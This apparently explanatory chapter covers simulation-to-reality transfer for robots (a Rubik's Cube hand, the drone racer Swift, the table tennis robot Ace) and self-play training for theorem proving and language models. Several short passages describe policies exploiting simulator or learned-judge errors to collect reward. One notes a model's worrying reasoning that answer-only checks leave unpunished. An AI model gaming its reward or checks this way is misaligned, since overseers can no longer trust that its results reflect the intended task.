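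Flexible parts are also hard to simulate. When a finger on the real hand bends, the segment nearer the palm moves before the tip, but OpenAI's original simulator moved both joints by about the same amount. Cloth and cables are even harder because they can bend almost anywhere.

### How a policy exploits the errors

A policy can exploit errors in a hand-built simulator just as it can in a learned world model. Suppose a robot hand can turn a cube's face with a firm grip or a quick flick. The grip takes four seconds and always works, while the flick takes two seconds but drops the cube if friction is below 0.7. OpenAI gave a reward of 5 for each goal the hand reached and -20 for dropping the cube. If the simulator sets friction at 0.8, flicking earns 2.5 per second and gripping earns 1.25, so training favours the flick. If the real friction is 0.6, the hand drops the cube on its first attempt.

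This problem doesn't show up in scores measured in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images, using only artificial images for training. In simulation, a version trained on images with uniform lighting and colours was off by 4°, compared with 6.5° for a version trained on varied images. On real images, the varied version was off by 8° and the uniform version by 129°, close to the average error of about 126° for a random guess.

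### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next, so the policy can't rely on any particular value. In the invented example, suppose friction varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.0. The flick now drops the cube half the time and averages 0.5 × 5 - 0.5 × 20 = -7.5 per attempt, so training favours the firm grip, which also works in reality.

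Someone still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real machine, and if they are very wide from the start, the task may be too hard to learn. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Begin with one simulated hand, with settings based on measurements of the real one.
2. Pick a setting, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at one end of its current range. Draw all the others at random.
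3. Run the policy under these conditions and average its results over many attempts.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
5. Repeat with other settings, while ordinary training continues on random draws from all the ranges.

This is another curriculum, like the growing distance between bases in Generals.io. By the end, the simulated cube measured from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and weighed from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

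The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to the conditions it met, so it did not have to use one cautious technique for every cube. In simulation, turning the whole cube onto another side took about 5.6 seconds at first and 4 seconds after some practice, although the network's weights stayed fixed. When the team erased the memory mid-trial, the policy slowed down again. A small network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

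### Correcting the simulator

Builders can instead make the simulator more accurate, most simply by measuring the real machine. OpenAI sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one, recorded their joint positions, and adjusted the simulator until the difference in positions was as small as possible.

Sony, which built Ace, measured how table tennis balls bounce. A ball that hits the table with vertical speed *v*, in metres per second, keeps a fraction 0.98 - 0.02*v* of that speed (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*). A ball that comes down at 5 metres per second therefore keeps 0.88 of its speed and rebounds at 4.4 metres per second.

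Formulas like this leave some error, which a model can learn from recordings of the real task. Ace uses a small neural network, trained on game data, to correct the predicted speed and spin of the ball after it hits the racket. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did something simpler for Swift. Their corrected acceleration is

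a = a_sim + a_res,

where a_sim is the simulator's prediction and a_res is the average error at the five most similar moments in the recordings. If the simulator predicts 20 metres per second squared, and at those five moments it was too high by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the corrected prediction is 19.

A policy can also keep learning on the robot itself, which removes the simulator's errors but brings back slow practice and breakages. None of the three robots did this. Swift's "fine-tuning" stage took place in the corrected simulator. Dürr and colleagues suggest learning during real play as a possible improvement to Ace.

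| Remedy | What it needs from the real world |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A rough idea of the plausible ranges, and real trials to check them |
| Automatic widening | Measurements for a starting point |
| Measuring the machine | Recordings of how it responds to known commands |
| Learned correction | Recordings of the task itself, with accurate tracking |
| Training on the robot | Long practice, a way to measure reward, and repairs |

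### The Rubik's Cube hand

Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns that would solve the puzzle, and the policy controlled the hand to carry them out without dropping the cube. OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation on the system it had built for OpenAI Five, using 64 GPUs and about 29,000 processor cores for several months.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested their methods on a plain block, which the hand had to rotate into up to 50 requested positions, one after another.

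| Choice of ranges | Average successes in simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one trained with automatically chosen ranges, but far worse on the hardware. An older policy had averaged 18.8 successes in OpenAI's previous experiments but averaged only 4.0 when the team ran it again. The team attributes the drop to changes in the hand and the simulator since then. A policy that transfers successfully from simulation to a real robot may therefore fail after routine modifications to that robot.

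Each Rubik's Cube trial used the same difficult scramble, which required 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 rotations of the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is about as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The team also counted how often the hand got halfway through.

| Policy | Steps completed, out of 43 | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
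| Hand-chosen ranges | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, best policy | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In every row but the last, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never finished.

The 20% rate represents two successes in the policy's ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The test was harder than usual because almost every scramble can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns, but the low rate mostly reflects how many steps had to succeed in a row. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

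The wider ranges probably explain much of the improvement. On average, the best policy could handle ranges at least 2.8 times as wide as the hand-tuned policy could. It had also trained for much longer, but the block experiment shows a clear advantage even with equal training time. The hand could turn the cube several times while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. But the team didn't measure these trials systematically.

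### Swift

Swift races through a course of seven square gates, using only its own camera and motion sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded it at every step for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and penalized it for crashing. Training its first policy took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

That policy then flew the real course for about 50 seconds in total, while an external tracking system recorded its exact position. The team used the recordings to model the errors in the simulator and in Swift's own position estimates, and trained the policy further with both corrections. A second round of recording and training brought almost no improvement.

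Swift needed more real data than the 50 seconds. Its basic simulator already contained detailed measurements of the motor controller and a model of air resistance fitted to earlier flights on the same track. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
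| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, but a pilot only as good as its opponents would win at least that many about one time in five by luck. Its times are better evidence that it was faster. Swift set the fastest race time by half a second, and its laps were quicker on average and more consistent. It also reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took only 30 pictures a second and theirs took 120.

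Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It had not trained to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can often fly on. It could also fail if the lighting or the look of the course changed, because its vision system relied on everything looking as it had in training.

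In simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained with domain randomisation but without the recordings. When the tests included realistic air resistance or sensor errors, that policy could not complete a single lap. This seems to contradict the results from the robot hand. One likely explanation is that a hand can slow down and adjust its grip, while a policy flying a drone at its physical limits must be tuned to that particular drone. But the team designed the comparison, and the policy without recordings might have performed better with better-chosen randomisation ranges.

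### Table tennis against people

Ace is a robot arm with eight joints, mounted on rails. Cameras around the court track the ball and measure its spin from the movement of the printed logo. Ace's policy learned one shot at a time in simulation. Each attempt started with a ball flying towards the robot, which either hit or missed it, ending the attempt. The reward depended on whether the ball landed on the other side and, in some versions, on how closely the shot matched a requested aim and spin.

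The practice shots came from data on real play, because trying to cover every possible shot works less well. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), which describes an earlier robot from Google DeepMind, notes that the balls a player meets in competition are very different from the set of all possible balls.

In April 2025, Dürr and colleagues tested Ace under nearly standard rules against seven players who had never faced it. Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and semi-professionals (defined by the team as players with over ten years of intensive training). It lost both matches against professionals, winning one game out of seven. The human players won points by hitting harder than usual. Ace's winning shots were no faster than its other returns, which suggests that it won through consistency.

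Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
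| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Each percentage covers only a few matches, and Sony published the results itself. Still, Ace had clearly gone from losing to professionals to beating many of them. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power might break through its defence.

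Better simulation contributed to the improvement. Sony used its match recordings to correct the models of the ball's flight and bounces, and added professionals' shots to the practice set. Because it also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and shortened the camera delay, nobody can tell how much each change helped.

Nearly all the professionals were new to Ace and found it hard to read. Hirano said she could not play the usual mind games with it. In April 2026, Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* quoted Dürr as saying that professionals were still "very good at adapting to their opponent and finding weaknesses". As with AlphaStar, a few first matches are a weak test of whether a determined opponent could find a flaw.

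### Running is easier to transfer than handling

In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026). The result shows how much two-legged robots have improved, though a road race is little evidence of how well they handle rough ground.

Humanoids are now trying sports that combine footwork with hitting a ball. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) describes a twelve-team tournament in Beijing that August, which a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won. The robots played one another and, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), relied on ten cameras around the table instead of onboard vision. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence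 than Ace's matches against people.

There are good reasons for movement to transfer better than handling. A running robot mostly has to deal with its own body, which its builders can measure, and it touches the ground only with its feet. The next step can often correct a bad one. Progress is also easy to score by distance covered and number of falls.

A hand touches an object in many places at once and hides part of it from the cameras. The object may be new, with unknown weight and friction, and one slip can end the attempt. Akkaya and colleagues gave their simulated cube 66 separate ways to move and still thought it impossible to model the real cube accurately.

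The three robots fit this pattern. Swift, which touches nothing in normal flight, beat champions. Ace touches a ball for an instant and now beats many professionals. The hand was in constant contact with its cube and usually failed the full test. The robots also differ in age, budget and hardware, so the comparison is only suggestive, and all three dealt with a narrow set of objects. The hand's 20% success rate was for a single cube, so it doesn't show how often a robot could pick up and use the varied objects in a kitchen.

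### Can a better simulator close the gap?

Two reasons for optimism are the small amount of real data needed to correct Swift's simulator and Ace's progress in a year. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, presents simulation as a cost-effective way to develop the next generation of robots. Where engineers can't write down the physics, a world model might learn it from recordings, though the model would have errors of its own.

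Simulating some tasks takes more than accurate physics. Dürr and colleagues write that they could not train the robot Ace to win matches, because that would require a model of how people respond to its shots. They rewarded it for good returns instead.

Self-play wouldn't easily solve this problem. Two simulated copies of Ace could play full matches, but each would practise only against shots a robot arm can make. The minimax guarantee covers only the strategies available to the simulated opponent, and human players can produce far more spin than Ace. Sony AI says Ace has to face progressively stronger people to learn how they play.

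Ace's success also shows that training can work without a score if there is a good substitute, since returning the ball well is close to what wins at table tennis. A good substitute is harder to find for tasks such as helping someone out of bed or tidying a room. A simulator with perfect physics could predict where every fold of a blanket ends up, but someone would still have to decide whether the person was comfortable or the room tidy. Builders can train a network to make that judgement, but the policy can then exploit the network's mistakes as well as the simulator's.

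Better simulators will probably be enough for tasks like racing, where success is easy to measure and most of the remaining error is physical. For work with people or with loosely defined goals, they would make practice more realistic, but someone would still have to define what the robot should be practising for.

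## Proofs, code and language: self-play outside games

A program can tell whether it has won a game of chess, but someone has to decide what counts as a tidy room. Mathematics and programming fall somewhere in between. A computer can check many of the answers, but there is no opponent and no starting position that leads to every problem. Researchers have tried several substitutes for what a game provides:

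| Task | Rules | Result | In place of an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | The logic of a proof checker | The checker accepts or rejects the proof | A large stock of problems |
| Programming puzzles | A programming language | A computer runs the program | Puzzles the model sets itself |
| Maths problems without a checker | None that software enforces | The model's own most common answer | Problems the model sets itself |
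| Simple games, as practice for maths | The rules of the game | A win or loss in the game | A copy of the model |

### Mathematics as a one-player game

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user enters a statement and then a series of tactics, which are short commands that each advance the proof. After every tactic, Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals.

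Suppose the statement is that for every whole number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. The first tactic could define *p* as the smallest factor, other than 1, of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. That leaves two goals, showing that *p* is prime and that *p* is larger than *n*. The first holds because any factor of *p* between 1 and *p* would also divide *n*! + 1, so *p* would not be the smallest. The second holds because a *p* no larger than *n* would divide both *n*! and *n*! + 1, and therefore 1, which is impossible. Once no goals remain, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the whole proof.

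Proving a theorem in Lean works much like a one-player game. The facts and goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and a complete proof is a win. Lean computes the effect of each move exactly, and a program can return to any earlier position.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned to prove theorems by treating proof as a game. It receives a reward of -1 for every tactic, or proof step, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps still needed. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. A split into parts of 2 and 5 steps is therefore worth -5, while one into parts of 3 and 4 steps is worth -4, although both take seven steps in total. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

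AlphaProof searches much as AlphaZero does, with a network that suggests tactics and estimates values. But tactics are text, so there is no complete list of legal moves. Instead, the network samples some tactics at each position, and more at positions the search visits often. When a goal splits into subgoals, the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them. AlphaProof also never has to commit to a move, since there is no opponent. It extends a single tree until it finds a proof or reaches its compute limit.

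### Eighty million problems

AlphaZero could reach all the positions it needed by playing from the start of the game, but DeepMind had to find problems for AlphaProof. It collected about a million in ordinary language and used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate them into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. The training system favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. This kept the difficulty near the program's level, as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

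AlphaZero began with random moves, but AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. These proofs also made up a tenth of each training batch during the main stage of reinforcement learning. That stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating problems into Lean took about 100,000, for a total of nearly 500 years on one chip.

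For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the question. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and uses the most promising ones to produce more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then practises on them and on the original until it proves the original or runs out of time.

Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

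| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses a thousand times as much computation as the second and solves about 15 percentage points more of each set. AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

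At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions, far longer than the contestants had. It also relied on experts to translate the problems into Lean by hand and, where a question asked for an answer as well as a proof, on Gemini to supply 500 guesses. AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong guesses for two of the problems, but only 7% for the hardest one.

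Later programs have achieved more with Lean. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, and two others solved all twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. Some have also produced formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### What the proof checker cannot judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, 3 - 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A translator who overlooks this when putting a problem into Lean can make a hard problem easy or false, and Lean will accept a proof of the easy version. If a translation contains contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them.

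Translation mistakes are common. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, DeepMind's translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems in the sample. Human translators make mistakes too. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in a public set of test problems, and their experts failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems within a day.

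A mistranslation does little harm in training because the new statement is still a problem the program can practice on. It matters much more when a mathematician wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, though that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

Lean's feedback also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. AlphaProof's training system rates problems by "interestingness", but the rating only reflects how often the program has tried and solved them. A tedious calculation of the right difficulty would rate as highly as an important theorem. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question, along with inventing new concepts, which competition problems don't require.

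### Programming puzzles that a model sets itself

DeepMind had to collect its million problems from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had one language model write its own problems and solve them, and used the programming language Python to check the results.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output. Suppose the program reverses a list and removes the first item of the result, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. The model can turn this into three kinds of puzzle:

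- **Deduction:** given the program and [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and [2, 1], find an input that produces it. Python also accepts [1, 2, 7], because the program discards the last item of the original list.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Python tests it on further examples that the model has not seen.

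Before accepting a puzzle, the system runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. The model then attempts the puzzle several times. If it succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, its reward for setting the puzzle is

r = 1 - s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The reward is 0.875 for a puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one it solves seven times, and zero for one it always or never solves. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model can only just solve. Rewarding these puzzles is reasonably safe because Python confirms that the rare success is real.

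The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics problems, which had played no part in the self-play:

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
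| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems supplied by people. Its gains in mathematics are striking because it had practised only on code.

"Zero" means that this stage of training used no human-written problems. All four models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, and the gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama gained about 3 points on each measure, less than it did in a comparison that used human-written problems. The Llama version also sometimes produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying. Python checks only the answers, so the training does not discourage such reasoning.

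### Replacing the checker with a vote

Python can't check an ordinary maths problem written in words. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a majority vote instead. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, describe its cycle, which begins with two copies of the same language model:

1. One copy, the questioner, writes problems.
2. The other, the solver, answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the official one.
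3. The questioner earns the most when half of the solver's answers agree, and it loses some reward for repeating itself.
4. The solver trains on problems with a moderate level of agreement and earns a reward for matching the official answer.

If the solver answers 12 in five of ten attempts, R-Zero treats 12 as the correct answer even if it is wrong. Disagreement among the attempts can mean that a problem is hard or that it makes no sense, and R-Zero rewards the questioner in both cases.

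Li and colleagues ran the cycle for ten rounds, starting from a model that averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics tests. The average peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth. The comparison is probably fair to R-Zero, since its lead developer co-wrote the paper.

The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find out what had gone wrong. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The agreement filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the questions in the fifth round's training data were valid. The questions also became repetitive, with the three most common types making up 59.5% of a sample from that round.

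The official answers deteriorated as well. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that their accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. Li and colleagues found that by the tenth round only about 2% were correct, even among valid questions, so the solver was mostly learning to repeat its own mistakes. Their count gave no credit for missing or unclear answers.

To test whether invalid questions were partly to blame, they trained the same starting model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. The model scored 49.91 after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original.

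Their own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and compares each new question with eight others to detect repetition. It reached 51.92 in the tenth round, 5.75 points above the starting model. When the team removed the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. R-Quest makes no calls to a stronger model during the cycle, but it still relies on an outside checker, because its solver learns to recognise invalid questions from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements before the cycle starts.

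### OpenSIR and the problem of broken questions

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a majority vote but aims for more agreement. A single model writes and solves the problems, starting from "What is 1+1?". It gets the highest reward for problems on which about 70% of its answers agree, and an extra reward for problems that differ in meaning from its earlier ones.

The team compared OpenSIR with its own reruns of the two earlier methods. Unlike the models in the original experiments, these had already had extensive further training after learning from text. The table gives the change in each model's average score on seven mathematics tests:

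| Starting model | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | +1.1 | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.9 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | -0.3 | +0.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | -2.0 | -2.7 | +2.4 |

Kwan and colleagues have a stake in the result, and the original developers might have tuned their methods better. Still, Absolute Zero's large gains shrank or disappeared on models that were already well trained, even though Python checked every answer. Even when an exact checker guarantees correct answers, the puzzles may not teach the model anything new.

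Without OpenSIR's variety reward, the first model in the table scored 26.84, only 1.3 points above its starting score, instead of 29.57. Kwan and colleagues also lowered the minimum level of agreement from 50% to 10% to obtain harder problems, and the model's mathematics score fell even more, to 25.97. When they had GPT-5 solve a sample of the problems, the share of official answers that matched GPT-5's fell from 71% to 42%. Most of the extra difficulty apparently came from broken questions.

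Any method that relies on voting is limited because a model's majority answer is least reliable on problems at the edge of its ability, which should teach it the most. Kwan and colleagues report that OpenSIR's performance eventually levels off.

Not every such system has reached a plateau. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five. But R-Zero was also still improving in its third round, so five rounds may be too few to rule out a later decline.

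### Tic-tac-toe as practice for mathematics

Another way to avoid unreliable answers is to have language models play games with exact results and hope that the skill carries over. SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, does this with tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides and explains its reasoning before each move.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPIRAL subtracts the average result for that game and side from each result. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win from that side counts as 1 - 0.4 = 0.6. The second player then averages -0.4, so a win counts as 1.4. This prevents the model from getting too much credit for moving first.

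The result of a game shows whether a line of reasoning won, but not whether it would be useful elsewhere. A model might learn that a king beats a queen, which doesn't help with algebra, or learn to list the possible cases and calculate an average, which does. Stratagem therefore has GPT-4 grade the reasoning and changes the training signal to

A = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

A_game is SPIRAL's adjusted result. The factor φ, from 0 to 1, measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ, from -1 to 1, measures whether it develops over the game. A win worth 0.6 counts as 0.8 if φ and ψ are both 1, but as -0.2 if φ is 0 and ψ is -1. In the second case, training discourages the reasoning that produced the win.

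Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with SPIRAL and Stratagem. On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, the original model scored 50%, compared with 45% after SPIRAL training and 60% after Stratagem training. Stratagem also raised the score from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 edition.

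These tests are very small, with 40 problems in the AMC set and 30 in each AIME. Stratagem solved four more AMC problems than the original model and three more on each AIME. SPIRAL solved two fewer AMC problems than the original, so no benefit was reproduced on this test, but a difference of two problems could easily be chance. On a larger set of 500 problems, SPIRAL scored about 71%, 5 points below Stratagem.

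The evidence that training on simple games improves a model's mathematics is therefore suggestive at best. If Stratagem's advantage over SPIRAL is real, it also came from adding a judge trained on human writing. The researchers added the judge because the game's exact result gave too little information about the skill they wanted.

### How far can learning from experience spread?

Researchers disagree about how much of this will carry over to work outside mathematics and code. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are optimistic. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect AI systems to learn more and more from the results of their own actions, well beyond games. They predict that AI systems will "autonomously design and conduct experiments in fields like materials science, medicine, or hardware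 design" (quoted in Weston and Foerster, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, 2025).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the most consequential fields lack the kind of feedback that made self-play work in games.

The progress since 2024 of programs that prove theorems in Lean supports Silver and Sutton's argument. A proof checker gave theorem proving exact rules and an undisputed result, like those of Go, although the two activities once seemed very different. Absolute Zero adds some evidence that practice in a field with a checker can improve performance on problems in another field.

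R-Zero's collapse supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Its model could produce unlimited practice, but without independent feedback the practice eventually made it worse. This happened even in mathematics, where most questions have a correct answer. Weston and Foerster list unsolved problems in both self-play and self-evaluation. In self-play, these include keeping self-made tasks correct and varied, and in self-evaluation, making a model's own judgements reliable. Language models have become good at the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games have exact rules and a clear way to win.

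None of these systems shows that experience alone is enough, because all of them started from human text. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with extra training on code began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. What a model has learned from people therefore affects how much it gains from practice. This doesn't contradict the prediction that experience will drive later progress, but AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a poor precedent for it.

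The two positions are partly compatible. Learning from experience can spread to any field where people can build a fast and trustworthy check, and the disagreement is mostly about how many important fields that includes. Even in mathematics, building the check took a lot of human work. In 2024 Mathlib still lacked so much geometry that AlphaProof's developers could not state many olympiad problems in Lean. Medicine has trustworthy checks too, but a clinical trial can take years, and nobody can restart it from the middle to try a different treatment on the same patients.
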